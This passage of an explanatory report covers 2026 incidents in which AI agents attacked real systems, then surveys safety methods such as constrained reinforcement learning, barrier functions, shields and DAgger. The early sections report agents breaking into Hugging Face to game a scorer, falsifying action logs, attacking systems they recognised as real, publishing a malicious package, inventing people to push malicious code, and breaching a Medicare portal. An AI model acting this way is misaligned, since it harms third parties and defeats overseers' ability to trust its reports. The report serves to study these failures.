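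OpenAI and METR differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks. METR found that, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents could already produce a passing answer for any task. In their written reasoning, the agents assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not implemented such a check, so the simpler cheat of submitting the answer would have succeeded. Expecting a check did not make the agents return to honest work, which still scores nothing on an impossible task.

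METR's explanation is more convincing on this point because it rests on the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. But the transcripts were so long that METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. Under both explanations, the agents were trying to get a score they had not earned.

Nobody involved has found evidence that the agents wanted to do damage. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the intrusion, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and described it as mapping out what it could do. However, METR documents agents that joined the attack after recognising in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned task.

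The agents also tried to conceal what they had done. OpenAI says it observed attempts to falsify the record of an agent's actions, but none changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The two findings may concern different records.

The boundary around the agents was also faulty. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that it depended on a package server with unknown security flaws, and that OpenAI missed several chances to act. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July other staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the server. They took it offline, repaired the flaws they knew of and resumed testing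 two days later. According to the summary in CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the intrusion was as much a failure of alignment (the match between a model's behaviour and its developers' intentions) as of security.

Only OpenAI has provided evidence that training had reinforced this behaviour. METR's inquiry did not cover earlier incidents in training, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

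### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes six runs in which Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations.

In each test, Claude's instructions were to find a hidden piece of data by breaking into a machine on a fictional network. They described everything as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. Anthropic had therefore authorised an attack, given Claude false information about its environment and left it with internet access. An agent could have begun attacking a real company by faithfully following its instructions.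 Information Age reports that Meta disclosed a similar case in August, in which a misconfigured test gave one of its models internet access and the model hacked another company.

The models' behaviour matters more after the point where they had evidence that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs, attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs its reasoning eventually recognised the system as real, and it carried on.
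- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Its reasoning had noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that the setting was staged, partly because the systems' clocks gave the year as 2026.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it found evidence that the company was real, it stopped.

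Anthropic considers the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment (the harness is the program and test set-up around a model). That fairly describes how all six runs began. It fits the later part of the Opus 4.7 runs less well, because by then the model had the correct information on what its instructions had got wrong. Anthropic also sees a hint that newer models respond better, but acknowledges that three incidents in different tests are not a controlled comparison.

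Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Many of the other runs may never have come across a real system, so this rate does not measure how often Claude attacks one when it has the chance.

### The UK test with open internet access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its agents internet access so they could download tools. It also had the developers' cyber filters switched off, as was normal in its tests. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

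In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but warns that in several cases the outcome depended on an alert person because no technical barrier would have stopped the agent.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in their 44 runs combined. These rates are poor estimates of how often each model misbehaves because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and some later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

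No agent tried to break out of the isolated environment that protected AISI's own systems, and the internet connection worked as AISI had set it up. But AISI had left a gap in the authorised scope by not telling the agents to leave real people alone. It had not been clear that models with safety training needed this instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the task description also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. This mistake cannot fully explain the behaviour, because agents in other runs acted the same way even though they had everything they needed for the intended solution. AISI cannot yet tell when the agents were treating their surroundings as real and when as part of the exercise.

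### The Australian Medicare portal

Agents in ExploitGym and in the tests at Anthropic and AISI were all told to attack something, which might explain why they attacked too much. A breach in Australia began with a more ordinary task. On 18 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was working on a question about medical spending, which Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* describes as public spending on medicines for skin diseases in communities in the state of Victoria.

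According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics agency. It then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. It also read parts of internal program files and left a small test file on the server. In an email to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, but Dinheiro Vivo lists credentials among the things it viewed. The email is the more direct source, though it predates the Dinheiro Vivo report.

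The portal had a security weakness, and OpenAI had given the agent access to the live internet without the usual safeguards. Even so, breaking in was not a reasonable way to research spending on skin medicines. When honest research failed, the agent kept pursuing its goal and broke an unwritten norm, much as the gym assistant did.

According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI learnt of the access in August and notified the government on 10 September by writing to a public email address. Services Australia took the portal offline five days later. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have become known without that email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed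 data on at least five Australian government websites.

TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of "misaligned agent activity". This is a count of warnings, so it does not show how many of the organisations suffered a successful break-in.

### From test conditions to ordinary use

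In all of these incidents except the gym booking, the agents ran without some of the safeguards that protect ordinary customers. Anthropic's models had their safety training but not the filters and monitoring that the company adds to released models, which it says would have blocked the attacks. AISI sees no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

After the intrusion, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, though it tested only its own product on a single set of tasks. The number of incidents that still occur depends on the starting rate and on how much the model is used. If an unprotected model did this in 5% of runs, a hundredfold reduction would leave one run in 2,000, or 500 in a million comparable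 tasks. Most customers never give an agent a task like those in ExploitGym, but many will give one a task that it cannot complete by permitted means.

The gym booking incident happened during ordinary use, and the harm was that someone lost their place on a waiting list. A filter for signs of hacking might not have stopped it, because cancelling a booking is normal on a booking site. To identify this cancellation as wrong, the filter would have needed information about whose booking it was.

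## Training under safety constraints

The household robot broke the vase because the steps it saved were worth more than the penalty. Constrained reinforcement learning takes harm out of the reward. Each step of an episode gets a second number, the cost cₜ, which measures harm, and the designer sets a limit d on the expected total. Training then looks for the policy that solves:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

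Here J_r(π) is the expected total reward and J_c(π) = E[ Σ cₜ ] is the expected total cost. The designer has to decide how many collisions per task to tolerate, instead of how many points a collision is worth. The policy may still do harm up to that limit whenever doing so earns reward.

### Adjusting the price of harm

Standard training methods maximise a single number, so developers combine the two totals in a formula called the Lagrangian:

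L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is a price per unit of cost and cannot be negative. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and updating the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d))

The Lagrange multiplier rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while the cost is under it, at a rate set by the step size η.

Suppose a robot gets more done by hurrying but also bumps into more furniture. If it averages x bumps per task, it earns 12x − x² points. With no limit on bumps, its best choice is x = 6, which earns 36 points. With a penalty of λ points per bump, its best choice is x = 6 − λ/2. The designer sets a limit of d = 2 bumps and a step size of η = 1, and the penalty starts at zero.

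| Round | Price λ | Bumps per task | Bumps over the limit | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 |

The penalty per bump approaches 8 points, where the robot averages exactly 2 bumps and earns 20 points. A penalty fixed at 8 would have had the same result, but the designer would not have known that number beforehand, and the right number changes as the robot becomes more skilful.

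With η = 3, the penalty weight jumps from 0 to 12, at which the robot stops working altogether, and then swings through 6, 9 and 7.5. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) lists such oscillation among the method's well-known weaknesses, along with its sensitivity to settings like η. A limit of zero causes a different problem, because violations can never be below it. The penalty weight therefore never falls, and it rises as long as any violations remain. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used a zero limit for the constrained methods in its comparison because the aim was to avoid every violation.

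### SafeVLA

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a vision-language-action model in *SafeVLA*. They trained a simulated mobile robot with an arm, using a collection of 150,000 computer-generated indoor scenes. The robot had to find an object in one of several rooms, pick up an object in front of it, or find an object and then pick it up.

Each violation of a safety rule had a cost of 1. The five rules covered:

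- colliding or getting stuck in tight corners
- hitting something the robot had seen earlier but that was now out of view
- damaging fragile items near the target
- making a precariously placed object fall, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- touching dangerous equipment such as a lit stove.

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with FLaRe, an earlier method that trains such models by reinforcement learning for task success alone. They set the limit at 20% of FLaRe's cost, or about 2.3 for finding an object. Their multiplier started at 0.001 with a step size of 0.035, so an average cost of 12, which is 9.7 over the limit, would raise it by 0.035 × 9.7, or about 0.34, in one update.

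The results below are success rates, followed by the average cost per run.

| Task | FLaRe | FLaRe with a cost penalty in the reward | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, 12.4 | 75.0%, 4.8 | 86.5%, 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, 7.1 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 92.8%, 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5%, 43.4 | 45.0%, 18.2 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

Across the three tasks combined, SafeVLA had 84% fewer safety violations than FLaRe. However, the limit on violations was set relative to a careless robot, so a policy could average eight violations each time it fetched something and still meet the limit.

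The hazards in the training scenes mattered as much as the constraint. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the training in simple one-room scenes without the risky features, the average cost on the object-finding task rose from 1.9 to 5.0, slightly higher than with the penalty.

They also gave the robots tasks that were practically impossible. OpenAI's agents had looked for ways to cheat when given such tasks. FLaRe's average cost rose to 71.7, while SafeVLA's was 2.2. This is encouraging, but FLaRe's training had ignored harm, so the comparison does not show that a constraint works better than a penalty on such tasks.

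Another test used five new safety rules suggested by a language model, under which SafeVLA's cost was 0.5 and FLaRe's was 11.1. But at least 95% of the violations of each new rule also broke one of the original five, so this is weak evidence that SafeVLA avoids unfamiliar kinds of harm. A physical two-armed robot also performed the picking task, though the evidence is video demonstrations without measured rates.

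### SafeDojo and tests on a physical arm

*SafeDojo* (2026) goes further towards physical use. The robot practises inside a world model that predicts video of the result of each sequence of movements. One network scores the predicted frames for task success, and another estimates at each step the probability that the arm will touch an obstacle. Training then adjusts a multiplier as before. The collision examples came from a simulator, so the developers did not have to crash a real arm to collect them.

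On SafeLIBERO, a simulated set of tabletop tasks with obstacles, SafeDojo raised the share of runs that succeeded without a collision by 8.25 percentage points over the strongest of six alternatives, which included SafeVLA. When obstacles appeared in places not covered in training, it only roughly matched the best method that did not use a world model. SafeDojo also had the best average results across five tasks on a physical Franka arm. These tests covered only collisions, a much narrower range of harm than SafeVLA's five rules cover.

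### Rare severe harm

A limit on average harm allows severe harm if it is rare enough. Suppose the limit is 0.1 units of harm per task. One robot scuffs a wall, which counts as 1 unit, in one task out of 10. A more dangerous robot never scuffs walls but seriously injures someone, which counts as 1,000 units, in one task out of 10,000. Both average 0.1 units per task and satisfy the limit, but a fleet of the dangerous robots doing 10,000 tasks a day would injure about one person a day. If every violation counts as 1 unit, as in SafeVLA, the dangerous robot looks a thousand times safer than the other.

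Developers can instead limit a measure of tail risk, such as conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over a chosen percentage of the worst runs. In the worst 1% of runs, the scuffing robot's average cost is 1 and the dangerous robot's is 10, so a limit of 1 excludes the dangerous one. In the worst 10%, both robots average exactly 1, so the same limit would allow both. Tail risk is also hard to estimate. If the dangerous robot is trained for 1,000 runs, there is about a 90% chance that none includes an injury, and its measured cost would then be zero.

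*SafeDojo* defines a run's cost as the average contact probability over its 16 riskiest steps, so a long stretch of safe movement doesn't dilute a collision. But it then averages this cost over runs, like any other constrained method, and limits the average to 0.2. A run with three steps of certain contact and no other risk scores 3/16, or about 0.19, which is within the limit. In testing, the largest cost in any SafeVLA run was a thirty-fifth of FLaRe's largest, although SafeVLA's constraint did not require this.

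Tayal and Nambi use a worst-case measure from control theory called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. Let ℓ(s) be the safety margin in state s, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, with negative values meaning a violation. Leaving out a discount for later steps, the value of a state is:

V(s) = max over policies π of ( min over times t of ℓ(sₜ) )

V is the smallest margin the robot will have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. For example, a robot 1 metre from a wall and moving towards it at 2 metres a second has a margin of 1 metre now. If it can brake at no more than 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs 1.33 metres to stop, so V is −0.33 metres and it can no longer avoid the wall.

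Their method, ShieldVLA, trains a network to estimate this value. Training considers only the reward where the estimate indicates that the robot can stay safe, and only safety elsewhere. A Lagrangian penalty applies everywhere and can make a robot overly cautious even in an empty room. In one navigation task, replacing this switch between reward and safety with a Lagrangian penalty, using the same safety estimates, lowered success from 54% to 33% and slightly increased safety violations.

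ShieldVLA reduced the average cost from 9.0 to 5.5 on SafeVLA's task of finding and picking up an object, and raised the share of runs that succeeded without any violation from 34% to 49%. Averaged over ShieldVLA's five simulated tasks, cost was about 47% lower than SafeVLA's according to the paper's results table, although its abstract gives 57%. Depending on the task, 32% to 68% of ShieldVLA's runs still failed or included a violation.

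The method looks for the worst moment in a run, but it averages over chance events, such as whether somebody steps out of a doorway. The value is also a learned estimate, so Tayal and Nambi report the safety they measured but do not claim to guarantee it.

### Control barrier functions

An action filter checks each action that a trained policy proposes and changes it if necessary. One way to build a filter is with a control barrier function h, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter requires:

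dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall. As long as the condition holds, h stays at or above its starting value times e^(−αt), which never becomes negative.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from people, and h is its distance from the nearest person minus 0.5. When the robot is 1.5 metres from someone standing still, h = 1. If it drives straight at the person at speed v, h falls at rate v. With α = 1 per second, the condition is −v ≥ −1, so the robot may go no faster than 1 metre a second. The limit falls to 0.5 metres a second at 1 metre from the person, and to 0.1 at 0.6 metres. If the policy proposes 1.4 metres a second when the robot is 1.5 metres away, the filter reduces the speed to 1, the smallest change that satisfies the condition.

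The guarantee depends on the robot's physical abilities and on its measurements:

- If the person walks towards the robot at 1.2 metres a second, the robot has to back away at 0.2 or more. It can't do this with a wall behind it.
- A robot that can brake at only 0.4 metres per second squared needs 1.25 metres to stop from 1 metre a second, but it has only 1 metre before it gets too close. Its barrier function must include its braking distance.
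- If the camera measures 1.5 metres when the person is 1.2 metres away, the filter allows 1 metre a second when the limit should be 0.7.

AEGIS, the filter from *VLSA* (2025), works with existing vision-language-action models without retraining. *VLSA* criticises methods like SafeVLA for the cost of retraining and for treating safety as a soft objective. It reports a 59% improvement in obstacle avoidance and a 17% increase in task success, presumably because hitting an obstacle often ruins the task. SafeDojo's developers object that barrier functions need exact geometry and camera calibration, which they consider impractical in open settings.

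Each camp's criticism of the other is correct, since the filter's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its measurements and constrained training gives no guarantee for an individual run. Filters can also prevent useful work. In Tayal and Nambi's comparison on SafeVLA's object-finding task, a barrier-function method that learns from images had a slightly lower cost than ShieldVLA (1.22 versus 1.44), but only 24% of its runs succeeded without a violation, compared with 68% for ShieldVLA.

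A robot trained under safety constraints can also have safeguards during operation, and Feng and colleagues recommend adding hardware that blocks unsafe commands. However, a filter added only after training can, by changing the robot's actions, lead the policy into states it never encountered in training.

### Shields and permitted-action lists

Barrier functions suit quantities that change smoothly, such as distance. For rules about separate events, engineers can use a shield, which checks the agent's actions against a logical rule. Alshiekh and colleagues described shields for reinforcement learning in 2018, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) cites their work alongside SafeVLA.

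To build a shield, a program starts with all the states that obey the rule. It removes any state in which every available action could lead out of the set, and repeats this until no such states remain. The shield then blocks every action that could lead out of the remaining set.

For example, a warehouse robot must never run out of charge away from its charger, and each move between squares uses one unit of charge. If the robot is four squares away with five units left, moving one square farther would leave it five squares away with four units. It would not yet have broken the rule, but it could no longer get back, so the shield blocks the move.

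For software agents, the simplest shield is a list of permitted actions. The program around the model checks each tool call against the list and blocks any that isn't on it. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, argues that the action space should include only actions that are each acceptable in normal circumstances, such as searching the web. If an action space is too open-ended for anyone to check this, he considers the agent unfit for deployment. An agent with a code terminal would be unfit by this standard because the terminal's action space is unusually large.

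A list of permitted action types can also be too coarse. One that lets an agent cancel bookings would not have protected the stranger on the gym's waiting list. The rule has to cover the details of the call, such as by letting the agent cancel only its user's bookings.

Actions that are each permitted can be harmful in combination. An agent allowed to read payroll files and send emails can leak salaries. A shield could prevent this by recording when the agent opens a payroll file and then blocking emails to outside addresses.

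### Penalties for side effects

Limits and filters apply to harms that somebody has defined, while side-effect penalties, also called impact measures, are meant to discourage unnecessary changes in general. One of them, relative reachability, penalises an agent when its actions make situations unreachable that would have been reachable if it had done nothing.

Attainable utility preservation uses goals instead of situations. The designer gives the agent n auxiliary goals unrelated to its task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward that the agent could still expect to collect for goal i after taking action a in state s. The penalty is the average change compared with doing nothing:

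penalty(s, a) = (1/n) Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing) |

Suppose an agent has to free up disk space, and its auxiliary goals are displaying the user's old photos, installing a large program and printing a report. Deleting the only copy of the photos lowers the value for displaying them from 10 to 0, raises the value for installing the program from 4 to 6 and leaves the value for printing unchanged. The penalty is the average change, (10 + 2 + 0)/3 = 4. Moving the photos to an external drive also raises the installation value to 6 but lowers the display value only to 9, so the penalty is (1 + 2 + 0)/3 = 1. If the full penalty is subtracted from the reward, the agent will move the photos as long as the extra work reduces its reward by less than 3 points.

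The formula also penalises gains in an agent's abilities. An agent that gives itself full control of a machine, as one did in OpenAI's training, can pursue many more goals than before, so its penalty would be large even if it had not yet damaged anything.

Turner and colleagues, who developed the method, first tested it in small grid worlds and then in the simulated world SafeLife, where preserving the agent's ability to pursue one randomly generated goal was enough to avoid many side effects. Estimating each Q would be much harder on a street or in a company network, which are far more complex than these worlds. The method also compares each action with doing nothing, which is a poor baseline for a car on a freeway.

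The penalty measures what the agent can achieve rather than what other people can. Removing a stranger from a waiting list hardly changes the agent's own options, so the penalty would be small unless one of the auxiliary goals depended on the stranger's place.

### Unobservable states

Osogami argues that safe reinforcement learning, barrier functions and impact measures share a flaw because they judge an action by the state in which the agent takes it, and nobody can fully define or observe that state in an open environment. He is mainly concerned with human extinction and irreversible global catastrophes, for which nobody knows which features of the world to monitor. He considers impact measures applicable only to relatively simple environments and notes that little research has studied them in partially observed settings. He would therefore assess sequences of actions, which an agent can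 always record, and limit how many actions the agent may take without human involvement.

The objection is weaker against methods that need only part of the state. The filter in the robot example needs only the distance to the nearest person. Where the robot's view is blocked, the filter can treat the nearest hidden spot as if someone were standing there. If that spot is 1.5 metres ahead, the robot may drive towards it at no more than 1 metre a second. This slows the robot, but the filter needs no information about what is behind the door. The payroll shield also needs only part of the state, because it depends only on the agent's own past actions.

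Constrained training requires information about harm mainly while the agent is learning. SafeVLA's simulator tracked the position of every object and could assign costs during training, while the trained policy acted on camera images and its recent history. This approach makes safety depend on how closely the simulator matches the real world.

ShieldVLA relies less on information from the simulator. A separate model scores each image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much of it is hidden. The developers then calibrate these scores using one label per run, which records whether anything unsafe happened. When Tayal and Nambi changed the colours and lighting in three simulated tasks, ShieldVLA's penalty for unsafe behaviour stayed below SafeVLA's every time. However, smaller scoring models failed on rare images, and training needs enough experience close to danger,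 which is hard to get when unsafe events are very rare.

Osogami's alternative has the same problem. He accepts that whether an action, such as cancelling a booking, is acceptable often depends on when, where and to whom the agent applies it. He defends ignoring the starting state because in some systems it stops mattering after enough steps, but he concedes that this is rarely true in the real world. One reason is that some harm is irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

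The objection is strongest against impact measures, which have to predict how an action affects a wide range of future possibilities. It also remains strong for harms nobody has thought to define. A filter can account for an undetected person, but only because its designer knew that people might be there.

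## Training in simulation and with human correction

Training in simulation is useful only to the extent that the simulator resembles the real world. Perlo and colleagues list the "reality gap" between the two as one cause of accidental harm. Developers try to narrow this gap before the agent leaves the simulator, then have people correct its remaining mistakes.

### Domain randomisation

Suppose a delivery robot practises at 2 metres a second in a simulator where every floor has a friction coefficient of 0.8. It needs 0.25 metres to stop, so a policy that brakes 0.3 metres from an obstacle never hits anything. On a real, wet floor with a coefficient of 0.4, the robot needs 0.51 metres and the same policy causes a collision.

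In domain randomisation, the developer draws new simulator settings ξ from a chosen distribution p(ξ), usually for each episode. Training then looks for the policy with the best average result over all the draws:

maximise E[ J(π, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

J(π, ξ) is the expected total reward of policy π under the settings ξ. *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026) draws static friction from between 0.3 and 1.6. On the most slippery floor in that range, the delivery robot would need 0.68 metres to stop. If the reward function penalises collisions heavily enough, the robot can learn to brake 0.7 metres away on every floor. It can also learn to judge from its first slip how slippery the floor is and adjust, if the policy takes recent observations and actions into account. In both cases, the developer only needs to know that the real floor's friction lies within the range.

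The same paper randomly shifts the robot's centre of mass, pushes the robot every two to three seconds and delays its motor commands by up to 10 milliseconds. *ODYSSEY* (2025), which trains four-legged robots to handle objects, also varies the mass at the end of the arm because the robot will carry different loads.

For robots that rely on cameras, developers vary what the camera sees. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, tested which variations help, using more than 10,000 trials on a physical two-armed robot. They trained a vision-language-action model on 100 simulated demonstrations per task and no real data. The five tasks included stacking bowls and hitting a block with a hammer. The table gives the average success rate across the five tasks.

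| Varied in the simulator | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2% |
| Clutter on the table | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.9% |
| Background | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 20.8% |
| Table height | 26.6% |
| All five | 37.8% |

Varying the geometry helped more than varying the scene's appearance. A policy trained at one table height can succeed by memorising a movement, but one trained at many heights has to use the image to decide how far to reach.

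Even with all five variations, more than six in ten attempts failed. The same policies succeeded 52.8% of the time in simulated tests with unfamiliar conditions, so the simulated results still overstated their ability. The difference was greatest for the hammer task, where they succeeded 49% of the time in simulation and 11.5% on the robot. In a separate comparison, adding reinforcement learning in a randomised simulator raised average real-world success from 5.6% to 42.8%.

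### Conditions outside the range

On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the delivery robot needs about 2 metres to stop. It was trained only on coefficients of 0.3 and above, so it still starts braking at 0.7 metres, which is too late. Its high average score in the simulator did not reflect this problem.

Ranges can be too wide. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three sets of ranges for a walking robot. The typical error in its forward speed was 0.35 metres a second with narrow ranges, 0.20 with intermediate ones and 0.27 with wide ones. The wide ranges did worse than the intermediate ones because a policy that has to cope with extreme conditions becomes cautious in normal ones. *Physical AI* describes an automatic version of the method, which starts from measured real values and widens or narrows each range depending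 on how well the policy performs at its edges. Neither version covers a property that the developer never thought to vary, so a robot that has practised on a thousand floor textures may still drive into a glass door.

Developers can also measure the real conditions. The survey describes one method that adjusts the simulator to match recordings from the real robot, and another that has the policy infer the current conditions as the robot moves. Both fail when different causes produce the same movement. A robot that accelerates slowly may have a heavy load or a weak motor, and the difference matters when it has to brake on a slope.

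Small errors in the simulator matter more when training includes a safety limit. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs an example in which a policy trained by domain randomisation breaks its limit in reality, even though every simulated environment is arbitrarily close to the real one. Suppose a warehouse robot may scrape the shelves at most 5 times per 1,000 trips. On the fast route, it scrapes them 4.9 times in every simulated warehouse but 5.1 times in the real one. The slow route causes only one scrape but earns less. The robot learns to take the fast route because it is just within the limit in simulation. More randomisation doesn't help if all the simulated warehouses produce too few scrapes, but training with a stricter limit, such as 4, would.

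### Practice in generated worlds

Engineers build an ordinary simulator by hand, so it contains only what they put into it. A learned world model like SafeDojo's predicts images. A world model trained on a large collection of video can produce scenes that no engineer modelled and no test vehicle recorded.

Waymo (2026) describes such a model for its robotaxis, built on Google DeepMind's general world model Genie 3. Waymo trained it further to generate laser-scanner readings as well as camera images. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, move other road users, or replay a recorded drive with the car acting differently. The company's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac.

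The post contains demonstrations but no measurements of whether practice in these worlds makes the cars safer. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) dates the announcement to 6 February, about ten weeks before an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road. The incident shows that a company can simulate a hazard without having a driving policy that handles it. It does not show that the simulated floods were useless, since the company does not say when or how it used them in training. The model may also be wrong about the events for which it is most needed, because there is little real footage for checking how a car handles in a tornado.

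In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) trained a version of the company's Gemini model to play three-dimensional games from the screen image, using a keyboard and mouse. The agent then practised in city scenes generated by Genie 3. One Gemini model set tasks, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and another scored each attempt from 0 to 100. The agent then trained on its scored attempts. Its scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised.

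These are the developer's own results, which it calls preliminary, and they come from navigation tasks without a physical robot. The scores also came from a Gemini model, so some of the gain could reflect behaviour that the model rates highly rather than better performance. A separate trial in a Viking survival game is less exposed to this problem. After practising by the same method, the agent got further through the game than before when following people's instructions, and it built a shelter within an hour. But the scoring criteria the team describes concern completing the task and avoiding unnecessary actions, so an agent trained this way becomes more capable in unfamiliar places but not necessarily more careful.

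### DAgger

Varied surroundings do not tell an imitating agent what to do after its own mistakes, and this is why small errors compound. Ross and colleagues, who analysed that problem, proposed an algorithm called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") to collect the missing examples:

1. Train a first policy on recordings of an expert.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches.
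3. Ask the expert which action they would take in each of those states.
4. Add these pairs of states and actions to the data, keeping all the earlier ones.
5. Train a new policy on all the data and return to step 2.

In the early rounds, the expert may control some of the steps so that a poor policy does not fail immediately in every run. After several rounds, the developer keeps the policy that performs best in new runs.

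Suppose a car trained to imitate an expert driver has a 1% chance at each step of drifting to the edge of its lane. The expert never drifted, so the training data contain no examples of a car at the edge, and half the times the car drifts there, it goes on to leave the road. Its chance of leaving the road is therefore 0.5% per step, or about 39% over 100 steps. In the first round of DAgger, the car reaches the edge many times, and the expert labels each case "steer back". If the retrained policy recovers 98% of the time, the chance of leaving the road falls to 0.02% per step, or about 2% over 100 steps, even though the car drifts as often as before.

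Keeping the old data prevents the policy from returning to earlier mistakes as it corrects new ones. Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, at least one of the policies has a low error rate in the states it reaches itself, if some policy of the chosen type can match the expert well across all the collected data. This low error rate is the condition for their smaller bound on the extra cost, uεT.

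The algorithm has to collect data while an imperfect policy controls the machine, which is acceptable in a simulator but dangerous on a road. The expert's task is also difficult, because they have to give the right steering angle from a recording without feeling how the car responds.

### Human takeover during reinforcement learning

When a real robot practises, a supervisor usually watches and takes control if something goes wrong. The learning program stores the supervisor's actions alongside the robot's own and trains on both. This gives the robot examples of how to recover, and it can still improve by trial and error beyond what the supervisor demonstrated.

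*UniIntervene* (2026) tested a version of this on five manipulation tasks with a physical UR7e arm. It added an automated agent that intervenes during training to reduce the work of the human supervisor, who steered the arm with a hand-held controller. Compared with HIL-SERL, an established method that relies on human corrections, the average success rate was 8.6% higher and human intervention was 57% lower. The paper measures intervention as the share of all robot steps under human control, over three training runs. A share of 10% with HIL-SERL, for example, would have fallen to 4.3%. One long rescue and twenty brief corrections can give the same share, although they have very different implications for the robot's safety.

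The timing of a takeover affects what the robot learns. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) recommends that the supervisor control the first three to five episodes completely and then let the robot explore until time runs out. After five failures in a row, the supervisor demonstrates the whole task again. This works for a robot arm at a bench, within safety boundaries, but the supervisor of a car cannot let it fail five times.

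Human corrections are also less reliable than those from DAgger's expert. *Q-OIL* (2026) recruited eight people to supervise a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot stopped making progress, and their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. The paper therefore treats corrections as hints that the robot may override. The tasks were harmless, but the pattern is a concern for safety training because supervisors might not step in when a robot is making progress but is about to hurt somebody.

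A handover can itself cause an accident. *ROVE* (2026) cites earlier work on robot hands in which a mismatch at the moment of takeover caused abrupt jumps and worse behaviour afterwards.

Rescues can also distort what a robot learns. Suppose a robot lets a cup slip, and the supervisor catches it and finishes the task. The run earns full reward, so a simple learning rule credits the slip as well as the rescue. Subtracting points for each takeover corrects this, but it also rewards anything else that keeps the supervisor from stepping in, such as making mistakes where the supervisor cannot see them. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) instead builds takeovers into the robot's estimate of future reward and adds a world model that accounts for them.

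### Practice environments for software agents

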